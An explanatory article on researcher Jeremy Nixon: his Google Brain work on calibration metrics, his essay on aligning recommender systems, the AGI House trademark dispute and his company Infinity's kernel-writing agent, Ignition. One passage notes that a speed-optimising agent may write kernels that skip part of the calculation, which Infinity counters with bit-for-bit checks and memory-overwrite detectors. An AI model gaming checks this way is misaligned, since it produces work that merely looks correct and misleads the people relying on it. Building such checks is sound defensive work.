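# Jeremy Nixon: from Google Brain research to AGI House and Infinity

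## Who is Jeremy Nixon, and what did he research at Google Brain?

Jeremy Nixon is an American machine learning researcher and company founder. After studying at Harvard, he worked on machine learning software at IBM around 2016, then spent about three years at Google Brain, a deep learning research group at Google. In 2019 he co-wrote a paper on measuring whether a neural network's confidence matches its accuracy. That year he also wrote an essay with Ivan Vendrov on aligning recommender systems, the software that picks a few items for a user out of very many. He founded the company Omniscience in 2021 and, around the end of that year, started the shared house that became AGI House. He has run the AI infrastructure company Infinity since August 2025.

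AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. A common definition is AI that can match or exceed people at almost any intellectual task (Buntz, 2026), but Kahn reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) that the industry does not agree on what the term means. Nixon uses the term for systems that already exist. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its users or society value, rather than a proxy that is easier to measure. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, using evidence and argument. Nixon and Vendrov proposed recommender systems to the movement as a problem worth working on.

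### Harvard, IBM and the dates at Google

Nixon studied applied mathematics, computer science and economics at Harvard, according to the notes for *Dreamers and Doomers*, his episode of the Manifold podcast. His Deep Tech Week speaker biography mentions only applied mathematics.

His first job was at IBM's Spark Technology Center, where he worked on deep learning for MLlib, the machine learning library of Apache Spark. Spark is open-source software for processing large datasets across many computers. The programme for the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Big Data Seville 2016* (2016) lists his talk on a new MLlib algorithm for neural network regression, which predicts numbers rather than categories. The network learns features from the raw data, layer by layer, so it can fit nonlinear relationships. He planned to demonstrate the algorithm on problems from computer vision, finance and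 the environment.

Emerson, Cai and Baker-White (2024), in *The Techbro Turf War Over AI's Most Hardcore Hacker House*, an article for Forbes, report that Nixon spent three years at Google Brain trying to make AI systems more trustworthy because he worried about controlling superintelligence. They give no start or end date. His published papers with a Google Brain affiliation begin in 2019. A reinforcement learning paper dated 9 December 2020 still carries his google.com address, while a large joint paper of June 2021 lists him under Google's Brain team with a private Gmail address. He therefore seems to have left in the first half of 2021, the year he started Omniscience. Counting back three years puts his arrival in 2018, or perhaps late 2017.

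### The problem of measuring calibration

A classifier, such as a network that sorts photographs into categories, gives every possible class a probability, and these add up to 1. Calibration is the match between those probabilities and how often the predictions are right. If a calibrated model gives a class a probability of 90%, that class should be the correct one 90% of the time. Formally, for every class y and every probability p,

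P(Y = y | p̂ = p) = p

where p̂ is the probability the model states. Accuracy does not guarantee this. A network can be right 95% of the time and still be 99% sure of everything, and anyone who has to decide whether to act on its output (a doctor reading a predicted diagnosis, say) needs to know which of its answers deserve doubt.

Researchers therefore adjust a trained network's probabilities. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 lowers the network's confidence. Researchers check whether an adjustment has worked by measuring calibration, but in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues argued that the usual measure is unreliable.

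That measure is expected calibration error, or ECE, which dates from 2015. In its usual form it takes the model's top prediction for each item, sorts these predictions by confidence into bins of equal width, and compares accuracy with confidence inside each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Bin b holds n_b of the model's N predictions, acc(b) is the share of those predictions that are correct, and conf(b) is the mean confidence of all predictions in the bin.

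The same predictions can give different calibration errors depending on how they are binned. For example, a model might make 50 predictions with confidence 0.6, of which 40 are correct, and 50 with confidence 0.9, of which 35 are correct. It is underconfident in the first group (80% right) and overconfident in the second (70% right). If all 100 predictions go into one bin, accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.75, so the error is 0. If each group has its own bin, the error is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2.

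Nixon and colleagues constructed a case where expected calibration error (ECE) fails with the usual ten bins. A model makes 450 predictions with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all right. All 1,000 predictions fall in the bin between 0.5 and 0.6. Accuracy in that bin is 0.55 and mean confidence is 0.553, so ECE is 0.003, which is close to perfect. With a bin boundary at 0.55, ECE would be 0.465.

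This kind of cancellation is only one of the flaws they list. ECE covers only the top prediction, although a physician may also care about the second or third most likely disease. It also pools all classes, so a model's overconfidence about one class can offset its underconfidence about another. Neural networks tend to be very confident, so most predictions fall into the highest bins. With the usual 10 to 20 bins, only one or two determine most of the score. Adding bins makes the measurement finer but also noisier, because each bin has fewer predictions.

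### The alternatives, and how they performed

The remedy in the longer revision of August 2020 is General Calibration Error, a family of measures with five settings. A measure can score all class probabilities or only the highest; treat classes separately or pool them; drop or keep probabilities below a small threshold; use bins of equal width or bins with equal numbers of predictions; and add up the gaps between accuracy and confidence as they are (the L1 norm) or square them first (the L2 norm), which gives large gaps more weight. Each setting has two options, so there are 32 measures, including ECE.

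Two members of the family have names of their own. Static Calibration Error keeps equal-width bins but averages over all K classes:

SCE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / N) × |acc(b,k) − conf(b,k)|

Adaptive Calibration Error instead divides the sorted predictions for each class into R ranges that hold equal numbers:

ACE = (1/KR) Σ_k Σ_r |acc(r,k) − conf(r,k)|

Equal-count ranges adjust to where the predictions fall. In the example with 1,000 items, dividing the top predictions into just two such ranges would give an error of about 0.42, where ECE gave 0.003. When all classes count, nearly all the probabilities on a task with many classes are close to zero, and they fill most of the ranges unless a threshold excludes them.

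Nixon and colleagues tested these choices on standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and ImageNet (a large set of photographs). Their main network for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was a Wide ResNet, a common design for image recognition.

Measuring calibration separately for each class changed how well recalibration methods appeared to work. Histogram binning, which replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed in the same bin on held-out data, cut ECE on ImageNet by 78%, from 0.0669 to 0.0147. It cut a class-by-class version of ECE by only 19%, from 0.2237 to 0.1810. Applying histogram binning to each class separately raised ordinary ECE from 0.0669 to 0.0831, but gave the lowest class-by-class ECE of the options, 0.1561.

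The most telling experiment ranked eight recalibration methods on CIFAR-10 by each of the 32 measures. Under ECE, temperature scaling came first and class-by-class histogram binning sixth, but the binning method came first under both Static and Adaptive Calibration Error. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one measure, so a researcher promoting a new method could often find a measure that favours it without doing anything improper.

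Nixon and colleagues recommend treating classes separately and using equal-count bins and the L2 norm. Their evidence about consistency comes from two sets of rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The first set compares a measure's rankings of recalibration methods as the number of bins changes from 10 to 50. The second compares different measures' rankings of ten trained models per dataset.

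| Setting | Same ranking with different bin counts | Agreement between measures: CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-width bins | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Equal-count bins | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Highest probability only | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| All class probabilities | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Classes separate | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Classes pooled | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
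| L1 norm | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| L2 norm | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Equal-count bins do much better than equal-width bins in the first column, but slightly worse in the other three. The L2 norm gives better agreement on two datasets, but worse agreement on MNIST and less stability when the bin count changes. None of the three recommended settings is best in every column. Agreement is also an odd criterion, since all 32 measures could agree and be wrong.

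In a further experiment, Nixon and colleagues tuned temperature scaling to minimise each measure in turn, then scored the results by ECE. On ImageNet the average ECE was 0.0213 after tuning on measures that pool the classes, as ECE does, and 0.0589 after tuning on measures that separate them. They conclude that ECE mostly favours tuning on measures that resemble it. The norm is an exception in their results. ECE uses L1, but on ImageNet the average ECE was 0.0267 after tuning on L2 measures and 0.0535 after tuning on L1 measures. The accompanying text has this comparison backwards. The printed formula for rank correlation must also contain an error, because it adds up absolute differences in rank where the standard formula squares them. For eight methods it cannot give a value below about 0.62, which is well above most of the reported figures.

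These flaws are matters of polish and don't undermine the paper's negative result, that ECE alone cannot settle which of two models is better calibrated. It is less clear what should replace ECE. Nixon and colleagues concede that equal-count ranges can become very wide where predictions are sparse. They also point out that no ground truth exists against which to check a calibration measure, and that different measures estimate different quantities. Any single number reflects a choice about what matters. For example, an unweighted average does not distinguish a tenfold difference in risk from a trivial one, even though the gap between 0.01 and 0.001 may be crucial for predicting a rare disease and the gap between 0.3 and 0.301 almost never is.

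ECE remained in use after the criticism, even among Nixon's collaborators. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021), which lists Nixon among its 26 authors, reports the ECE of eight methods on ImageNet. The calibration paper has also been cited outside image recognition, for example in *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Outcome Predictions with (Large) Language Models* (2024), which cites it together with Nixon's work on health records.

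### Other papers from Google Brain

*Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019) shows that models that are well calibrated overall can still disagree about individual patients. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, with Nixon fifth of eight authors, trained copies of one network that differed only in the random numbers used in training. One task was to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using records of 46,520 patients from a Boston medical centre. The copies were well calibrated and scored almost the same on the dataset as a whole. For some patients, however, their probabilities differed widely enough to change the best decision, which a hospital could not have detected by training only one copy.

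Ensembling means training several networks and comparing or averaging their predictions. Bootstrapping, a standard statistical way to make the members differ, trains each one on its own random resample of the data, in which some items appear twice and others not at all. It works well for decision trees but poorly for deep networks. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested a common explanation for the poor results, that each member sees fewer distinct items. Even after they adjusted for this, bootstrapping brought no benefit over simpler methods. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), which cites this result, has a more favourable subtitle, "Benefits of Prior Functions and Bootstrapping". *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) approaches the wider subject from the viewpoint of frequentist statistics, where bootstrapping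 has strong theoretical guarantees.

Nixon was also first author of *Semi-Supervised Class Discovery* (Nixon, Liu and Berthelot, 2020), which deals with data that fit none of the classes a network was trained on. The paper describes a system that sets aside items the network classifies with low confidence and groups them by similarity. It then checks which group a small second network can learn to recognise most easily, adds that group to the training data as a new class, and repeats. In the main test, Nixon and his colleagues removed the labels from half the classes in a dataset and let an oracle separate known from unknown items. After the system had added five classes, the share of correctly recovered labels rose from 85% to 91% on MNIST and from 67% to 73% on CIFAR-10. Those shares include the half of the data that kept its labels, so the starting figures are less impressive than they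 look. Deep Tech Week credits Nixon with work on "automated curriculum learning", in which a system chooses its own sequence of training tasks, and this paper comes close to that description.

He worked with two Google colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives the example of someone who hears a rooster before every sunrise and concludes that the rooster causes it. Moving to a place without roosters would correct the mistake. Their method similarly rewards an agent for actions that test its current model of cause and effect, then updates the model with the new data. In a simple grid world, this produced more accurate causal models than random exploration or ordinary reward-seeking.

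The main contribution of *Uncertainty Baselines* was a set of 83 ready-made, tested implementations for other researchers, covering 19 methods and 9 tasks. Nado and colleagues published them because papers on uncertainty often compared a new method with poorly tuned versions of old ones. The team used Robustness Metrics, a 2020 software library that Nixon had co-written, to evaluate models on unfamiliar data.

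### Venues and the Waymo claim

Speaker biographies present this record a little generously. Deep Tech Week describes highly cited papers at venues such as NeurIPS and CVPR, leading conferences in machine learning and computer vision. The calibration paper appeared at a CVPR workshop in June 2019 as a four-page paper with five authors, and the longer revision has seven authors. The bootstrapping paper appeared at a 2020 NeurIPS workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!". Workshops run alongside a conference and select their papers separately from the main programme. The health records paper appeared in the main proceedings of the Association for Computing Machinery's 2020 conference on health, inference and learning.

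Nixon also said on the podcast NET Society that he had invented "novel uncertainty estimation tools, some of which made it into Waymo", the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. This is plausible, because a self-driving car has to detect when its own perception is unreliable, and the calibration paper names autonomous vehicles as a critical application. But the claim rests on Nixon's word, since he did not identify the tools and the paper mentions no work with Waymo.

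## What did he and Ivan Vendrov argue about recommender systems?

In May 2019, while Nixon was at Google Brain, he and Vendrov posted *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, they urged effective altruists to work on the software behind the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix and Twitter. Vendrov probably worked at Google too, because a footnote to a later joint paper lists the same employer for both. He has since invested in Nixon's company Infinity.

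Companies tune recommender systems to increase clicks, time spent and daily active users. These are easy to measure, but in their essay, Vendrov and Nixon argued that they only weakly track what users care about. An aligned recommender would serve what a user would want with more information and more time to think, which may differ from what the user wants in the moment. For example, people could describe a long-term goal in plain language, such as getting fit, and the system would shift its suggestions slightly towards it. Or they could get a monthly summary of how they split their time between politics, sport and entertainment, and set the mix they would prefer. These controls have to take little effort to use. Facebook already let people rank particular friends higher, but the settings were so laborious that almost nobody used them.

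### The link to AGI alignment

Better feeds would be worth something in themselves, but Vendrov and Nixon thought the strongest reason to work on them was the benefit to AGI alignment. They named five technical problems that the two fields share:

- Robustness to attack. Intelligence agencies trying to sway elections and firms trying to climb search rankings attack recommenders constantly, with far more resources than a company's own test team.
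- Learning values from language. People can give a machine more information per second in words than in any other form, and stories and moral claims may carry human values unusually well.
- Getting more out of scarce feedback. If good human judgements are expensive, a system has to learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, or choose which examples people should label.
- Communicating with users. A safe system may have to explain its choices and ask people what they really want.
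- Understanding human limits. Schemes in which people supervise AI depend on how biased, attentive and self-aware those people are, and recommenders hold the largest records of real human decisions.

Alignment researchers at the time often tested ideas in small simulated worlds. A recommender can have billions of users, so a bad idea tested on one would fail quickly and researchers would learn from the failure. Vendrov and Nixon also expected early successes to attract money and talent.

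They conceded three dangers: false confidence, dual use and partial alignment. People who come to trust a well-behaved feed might hand more decisions to AI, even if the methods that aligned the feed stop working on more capable systems. A company that can reduce users' anger can also increase it, or bury criticism of itself. And a feed that filters out unpleasant emotions might also suppress warranted ones, such as anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

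### The estimate

Vendrov and Nixon offered two reasons why companies had not already built aligned recommenders, despite how useful they expected them to be. The research is hard and risky, and its results are a public good, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. They compared this to the history of AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular for image recognition. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, but invested heavily once it existed. They expected companies to invest heavily in aligned recommenders too, once somebody had shown them to be practical and profitable.

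In this model, aligned recommenders are inevitable, and altruists can only speed them up. The median guess was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years would bring the turning point three years closer. In the best case, a single good paper might bring it five years closer, and in the worst, extra effort would achieve nothing. Vendrov and Nixon saw about a 30% chance that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

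They then estimated what unaligned recommenders cost. People spent about 1 billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017, more than 1 billion on YouTube in 2019 and 140 million on Netflix in 2017. Vendrov and Nixon took 2.4 billion as the total:

2.4 billion hours a day ÷ 24 = 100 million people using the services at any moment = 100 million user-years per year

100 million user-years × 1% loss of wellbeing = 1 million quality-adjusted life years per year

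A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life in full health. The hours are reasonably reliable, so the result depends almost entirely on the 1%, which Vendrov and Nixon called conservative but did not derive from any study. They acknowledged that the cost could be a hundred times higher or lower. With their median guess, the figures imply 3 million QALYs from 30 to 150 person-years of research, or at least 20,000 QALYs per person-year, a return large enough to be a reason to distrust the inputs.

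Vendrov and Nixon based their estimate of the indirect benefit on figures from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. It valued the AI risk problem at 3 billion QALYs a year and estimated that doubling the $10 million then spent on it annually would cut the risk by about 1%. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the AGI alignment problem. They multiplied the two percentages to get a 0.01–0.1% cut in AI risk.

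80,000 Hours scored problems on a logarithmic scale for size, neglect and solvability, and added up the three scores. The essay's scores were as follows:

| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned recommenders, direct effect | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| Risks from AI, through recommender work | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |

For comparison, 80,000 Hours gave climate change 20 and AI risk 27.

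The second row does not fit the essay's own inputs. On the essay's scale, 1 million QALYs scores 8 and 3 billion scores 15, so two points represent a factor of ten. A cut of 0.01–0.1% in a 3-billion-QALY problem is worth 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, about the same as the direct benefit. Yet the table puts the indirect route three points ahead, a factor of about thirty. The multiplication may also understate the indirect benefit. If the work solved 1–10% of AGI alignment, one would expect it to cut the risk by much more than a hundredth of that. Vendrov added a note in his own name that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

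### Objections and replies

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, was the most persistent critic in the comments. He doubted that the essay had shown there was a problem. It had called recommenders extremely addictive and associated them with damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation, citing four sources. Two were news articles, which Shah dismissed. The third was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth was about phones, and Shah asked why recommenders should be blamed when the cause could just as easily be email.

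Vendrov agreed that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative" and wrote that he should have labelled his uncertainty better. A correction dated 18 October 2021 now follows the passage. It says that Shah is right about the evidence but that the main argument does not strongly depend on it. That is fair for the AGI argument, which needs only shared technical problems. It is less convincing for the direct estimate, because a 1% loss of wellbeing is hard to defend without evidence that different feeds would make people better off.

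Shah also argued that without a specific problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a change to a system used by billions will help or harm. Vendrov replied that some changes would be good in most circumstances, such as having recommenders aim for what users endorse on reflection, take instructions in natural language, or open their internals to researchers. Shah described how each could backfire. A model trained on too few considered judgements might promote something terrible that its training data never covered. People reflecting on their habits might remove all "unvirtuous fun" and then stop using the service. Others might use a language interface to collect evidence that their political opponents are awful. Researchers with access to the internals would find biases, and the bad publicity might force a company to drop a useful system. Shah offered these as illustrations and did not deny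 that some changes could do good.

The two also disagreed about whether lessons from recommenders would carry over to AGI. Shah thought anyone worried about AGI should work on it directly, because a recommender does not deliberately make plans in new situations. Vendrov called this "the real crux" and replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning and could carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. Shah thought most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before. Shah's argument seems stronger, since neither the essay nor Vendrov's replies included an example of an alignment method that had already moved from recommenders to more general AI.

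An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender asked how anyone would measure alignment. The engineer argued that users would surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so the system was already aligned in a basic sense. But people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If a service followed their stated wishes and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear what they had really wanted. The engineer added that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so its incentives ought to match what people are willing to pay for. Other commenters suggested using surveys or giving less weight to ratings made late in a viewing session. One proposed asking, as a minimal test, whether the user is better off because the recommender exists.

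Several commenters thought that business incentives were the real obstacle. One pointed out that Facebook could already build a switch to turn off inflammatory political news. Vendrov guessed that 99% of users would never use it, partly because they would not trust it to leave important stories in. He believed that most companies would optimise for a robust, well-validated measure of value to users, even if their short-term growth slowed somewhat. If he is right, the main problem is finding such a measure. Nixon's work on calibration, a much narrower property than value to users, suggests that this is hard.

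Vendrov wrote all the identifiable replies from the authors' side. Nixon seems to have stayed out of the discussion.

### Reception and the 2021 paper

The Centre for Effective Altruism gave the essay third place and $250 in its forum prize for May 2019. The prize's organiser was unsure whether fixing feeds would become a major focus of the movement, but praised Nixon and Vendrov for admitting their low confidence and discussing the risks of the work. Later forum posts linked to the essay, including a large list of candidate causes in December 2020 and a post on ideological fanaticism in February 2026.

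Vendrov and Nixon developed the subject in a paper with Jonathan Stray and Steven Adler of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the University of California, Berkeley. The 2020 workshop version lists neither Nixon nor Vendrov. The 2021 version, *What are you optimizing for?*, lists both, and a footnote explains that their employer had decided to withhold their names from earlier versions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) still cites the 2021 paper with only the other three authors.

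The paper argues that recommender designers can borrow ideas from alignment research, and largely drops the claim that recommender work will help with AGI. It begins with what companies had already done. Early recommenders were optimized for clicks, which rewarded misleading headlines. Companies responded by using other measures, such as how long a reader stays on a page, and later trained classifiers on examples of clickbait that people had labelled. Spotify defined a fair playlist as one that mixes artists of different levels of popularity. Facebook changed several of its systems in 2017 and 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", a stand-in for well-being, but had published nothing about the outcome.

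Stray and colleagues found the same three steps in most of these cases. Designers identify a concept such as clickbait, build a way to detect it, and adjust the ranking to show more or less of it. This works, but it is slow and deals with one problem at a time, often after the problem has spread. A fix can also cause new problems. For example, a company that optimizes for time spent instead of clicks may get less clickbait but more addiction. Designers also address only the problems that they and their friends happen to notice.

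The paper proposes four directions instead:

1. Better measures of alignment, drawing on the well-being surveys that governments already use and on shared tests for each type of recommender.
2. Participation by the people affected. In one project, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a food delivery charity each helped to build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to match deliveries. Participants saw the result as fair, and the distribution of food improved.
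3. Interactive learning of values, in which users steer the system directly and it keeps learning from them, so that it relies less on passive traces such as scrolling and autoplay.
4. Design around considered judgement. A service might show people a summary of their past month, give them time to reflect, and ask how well it matched their goals.

The first proposal partly answers the Netflix engineer's question, and the last closely resembles the monthly summary in the 2019 essay. The paper reports no experiments of its own.

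### What later field experiments found

Researchers have since tested some of these premises by changing real feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, published in Science in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked volunteers' X feeds for a week in an experiment with 1,256 participants. Those who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X users between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. According to Nature Asia, the algorithmic feed raised engagement and moved users towards conservative policy priorities, while switching it off had little effect. So ranking does influence people, as the essay assumed,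 though modestly. In the largest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), again including Hadfield-Menell, compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own for 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Partisan hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small amount. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, which gives some support to the essay's prediction that companies would adopt better rankings once they proved affordable. The results don't support the 1% estimate, since users reported slightly worse experiences and the study found no effect on well-being. However, these rankings ran only on desktop computers and mostly aimed to reduce polarisation. Nobody has yet tested at this scale a feed built around what its users would want on reflection.

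## What has he founded since Google Brain?

Since leaving Google, Nixon has started two companies, Omniscience and Infinity, and a shared house called AGI House. Omniscience, founded in 2021, generates books with language models. He seems to give it little prominence now, since Infinity's 2026 announcements mention Google Brain and AGI House in his background but not Omniscience. AGI House became much better known, and a dispute over its name has reached federal court.

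### Two communities called AGI House

A hacker house is a home where programmers and founders live and work together. Fortune (2023) reported that AI workers were filling such houses in San Francisco's Hayes Valley, nicknamed "Cerebral Valley". The biggest was reportedly Genesis House, a 21-bedroom building founded in March 2021.

Nixon's house was a rented mansion in Hillsborough, a wealthy town south of San Francisco. He first called it NeoGenesis and later renamed it AGI House. Two separate communities now use that name. Rocky Yu runs the one in Hillsborough, and Nixon runs one in San Francisco.

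The two men disagree about how this happened. Yu's company, AGI House LLC, sued Nixon for trademark infringement, and Nixon filed his own complaint on 17 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *‘AGI House’ AI Event Trademark Fight Expands With Countersuit* (2025), Nixon said he had hired Yu as house manager and Yu then secretly took the brand. He accused Yu of trying to "rewrite the founding story of AGI House". According to the Daily Journal's *Entrepreneur says manager stole AI mansion, denying he abandoned it* (2025), Yu says Nixon was a co-founder who abandoned the project and wanted to come back once it had succeeded. Nixon denies abandoning it and says Yu froze him out and took the trademarks and web domains.

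So Yu does not seem to dispute that Nixon helped found the house, but they disagree about whether he gave it up. That matters legally because US trademark rights come mainly from using a name in business, not from registering it first. If Nixon was already using the name and never gave it up, he has a strong claim to it. If he stopped using it and did not intend to resume, he would have lost his rights to it, which would favour Yu.

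Yu has a trademark registration for "AGI House", but it is a weak one. The trademark record, as copied in trademarkregistration.app's *AGI HOUSE*, shows that he applied on 10 January 2024 for business incubation, networking events and venture capital, and claimed to have first used the name in February 2023. An examiner raised objections on 14 August 2024, Yu's side replied the next day, and the trademark office approved the name for the Supplemental Register on 16 August. That register is for names that mostly describe a product or service, so the examiner probably found "AGI House" too descriptive. Courts do not presume that the owner of a Supplemental Register registration has an exclusive right to the name, as they do for the main register, so Yu would have to prove that the public associates the name with his business.

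The registration took effect on 26 November 2024, and a case to cancel it opened on 12 March 2025. The lawsuits were still open in December 2025, and no news outlet appears to have reported a ruling or settlement since.

The shared name makes it hard to tell which house did what. A website that appears to belong to the Hillsborough AGI House starts its founding story with Yu in 2022, although Nixon had started the original house around the end of 2021. The site describes a community that invests in founders and runs free events for people it selects. The Hillsborough house's newsletters cover a build day with three winning teams, an event with the team behind Google's Gemma models, and Yu's remarks in São Paulo, none of which were Nixon's events.

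News reports and Nixon's own company have added to the confusion. The Daily Journal places the disputed mansion in San Francisco. In its July 2026 funding announcement, which Barchart carried as *Infinity Raises $15 Million in Seed Funding to Build the Software Layer*, Infinity credited a San Francisco-based AGI House with launching "hundreds of startups and projects", then gave the same credit to "the AGI Houses" in San Francisco and Hillsborough together. The announcement named none of the startups, so readers cannot tell how many came from the house Nixon runs now.

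### The software that new chips lack

Nixon has run Infinity, a San Francisco company, since August 2025. It writes software that lets AI chips run inference, the process of using a trained model to produce output.

A developer usually writes a model in Python with a framework such as PyTorch. The framework passes each step of the model to a kernel, a low-level routine that carries out one mathematical operation on a particular chip. This takes little effort on Nvidia's chips because Nvidia has spent nearly twenty years building CUDA, the software layer underneath, but a new chip has no equivalent when it comes out.

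Kernels are hard to write well. To multiply two large matrices, for example, a kernel has to cut them into blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, share the blocks among many processing units, and fetch the next ones before any unit runs out of work. The best arrangement depends on the chip and the model, so engineers have traditionally tuned kernels for each combination. By the time they finish, developers may have moved on to a different model.

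Infinity argues that this is much of the reason Nvidia holds an estimated 80% of the market for data-centre AI chips. In its view, chips from AMD, Qualcomm and Amazon's cloud division are often as good as Nvidia's, but working software for them takes too long to develop.

### How Ignition works

Infinity's AI agent, Ignition, writes this software. It writes a kernel, tests whether the kernel gives the right results, measures its speed and uses the measurements to write a better version. Ignition also builds the tools that kernel engineers rely on, such as compilers, which turn source code into instructions for the chip, and profilers, which show where a program spends its time.

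People still decide what Ignition should build. In SiliconANGLE's *Infinity raises $15M to run AI inference on any chipset* (2026), Nixon gave an example in which engineers choose to have a compiler that arranges data in memory, and Ignition builds it. Infinity's funding announcement describes "critical human steering" throughout the process but also claims that Ignition works without human kernel engineers. Both could be true if engineers choose the design and Ignition writes the kernels.

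New chips are particularly hard for an AI agent to work with, because many have private instruction sets that hardly appear in its training data. Infinity therefore builds decompilers, programs that translate a chip's executable code back into something closer to ordinary source code, so that Ignition can use it.

Testing is just as important, since an agent that optimises for speed may write a kernel that skips part of the calculation. Nixon told SiliconANGLE that Infinity builds "bit-for-bit" checking systems and detectors for code that overwrites memory it should leave alone. A kernel can fail a bit-for-bit check just by adding the same numbers in a different order, because computers round the result of each addition and the last digits can change.

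Ignition grew out of Nixon's older interest in what he calls "automated invention". He once built a program called Omega that invented machine learning algorithms and scored them in a loop, according to The Next Web's *This startup raised $15M to break Nvidia's tightest grip on AI*.

Infinity also describes Ignition as recursively self-improving. The phrase usually refers to an AI system that makes itself more capable, then uses its new ability to improve itself again. Infinity uses it more narrowly to mean that Ignition records what worked and what failed, turns successful techniques into tools, and keeps a representation of the problems it has solved so that later runs go faster. This could make Ignition much better at writing kernels, but Infinity has not described it redesigning the AI model that powers it.

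### The test against vLLM

Infinity's main result on an Nvidia chip is for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In one day of automated work, Ignition produced inference software that generated 34% more tokens (words or parts of words) per second than vLLM, a widely used open-source program. Nixon said the test used a single Nvidia H100 and that nobody had independently validated the result.

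Infinity also advertises a 14-fold gain on the same model, from about 1,400 tokens a second to more than 20,000. The two figures use different starting points. If 20,000 is 34% better than vLLM, then vLLM managed about 15,000:

20,000 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 14,900 tokens a second

The 1,400 figure must therefore be relative to a much slower baseline than vLLM. The 34% figure is more useful because customers could already get vLLM for free.

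Even 20,000 tokens a second is not the speed that one user would see. Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. In ordinary generation, the chip has to read nearly all of them from memory for every new token. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which sets a limit for a single user:

3,350 ÷ 16 ≈ 210 tokens a second

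To reach 20,000, the chip has to serve roughly a hundred requests at once, producing a token for every request each time it reads the parameters. The advantage over vLLM could depend on the number of requests, the length of the prompts and vLLM's settings, none of which Infinity gave in its announcement. A gain of 34% is believable, since vLLM has to support many models and chips while Infinity could tailor its software to one model and one chip. But a result for a single model on the industry's best-supported chip is little evidence of whether Infinity can keep its central promise, which concerns chips with hardly any software.

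### The work on d-Matrix's chip

Infinity's work with the chipmaker d-Matrix is the better test of that promise. Corsair, d-Matrix's chip, is designed to avoid the memory bottleneck by keeping a model's parameters in SRAM, very fast memory on the chip, close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so the difficulty is fitting everything in.

Infinity described its solution in August 2026 in an announcement that Barchart carried as *Infinity’s Agentic Tools Get AI Chips Inference-Ready in Days*. It combined four ways of dividing up the work:

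- Pipelining splits the model's layers between the card's two chip packages, so that little data has to cross from one to the other.
- Tensor parallelism divides the large matrix multiplications among 16 hardware groups, which the announcement calls gangs.
- Head-parallel attention gives each of the model's attention heads its own gang. Attention heads work out which earlier tokens matter for the next one, and in this arrangement they can do so without exchanging data.
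- Batch parallelism gives each text that the chip is processing its own section of memory, which holds the stored results from that text's earlier tokens.

The parameters stay in place the whole time, while temporary results give up their memory as soon as the chip has finished with them.

Infinity built three tools to find and check this arrangement. A profiler ran code on the chip to measure each instruction's actual performance. A compiler called MemoryScope searched for ways to lay out the model in memory, and its checker looked for memory errors before any code ran on the hardware. A debugging agent paused the model at chosen points and inspected its memory to find where numerical errors began.

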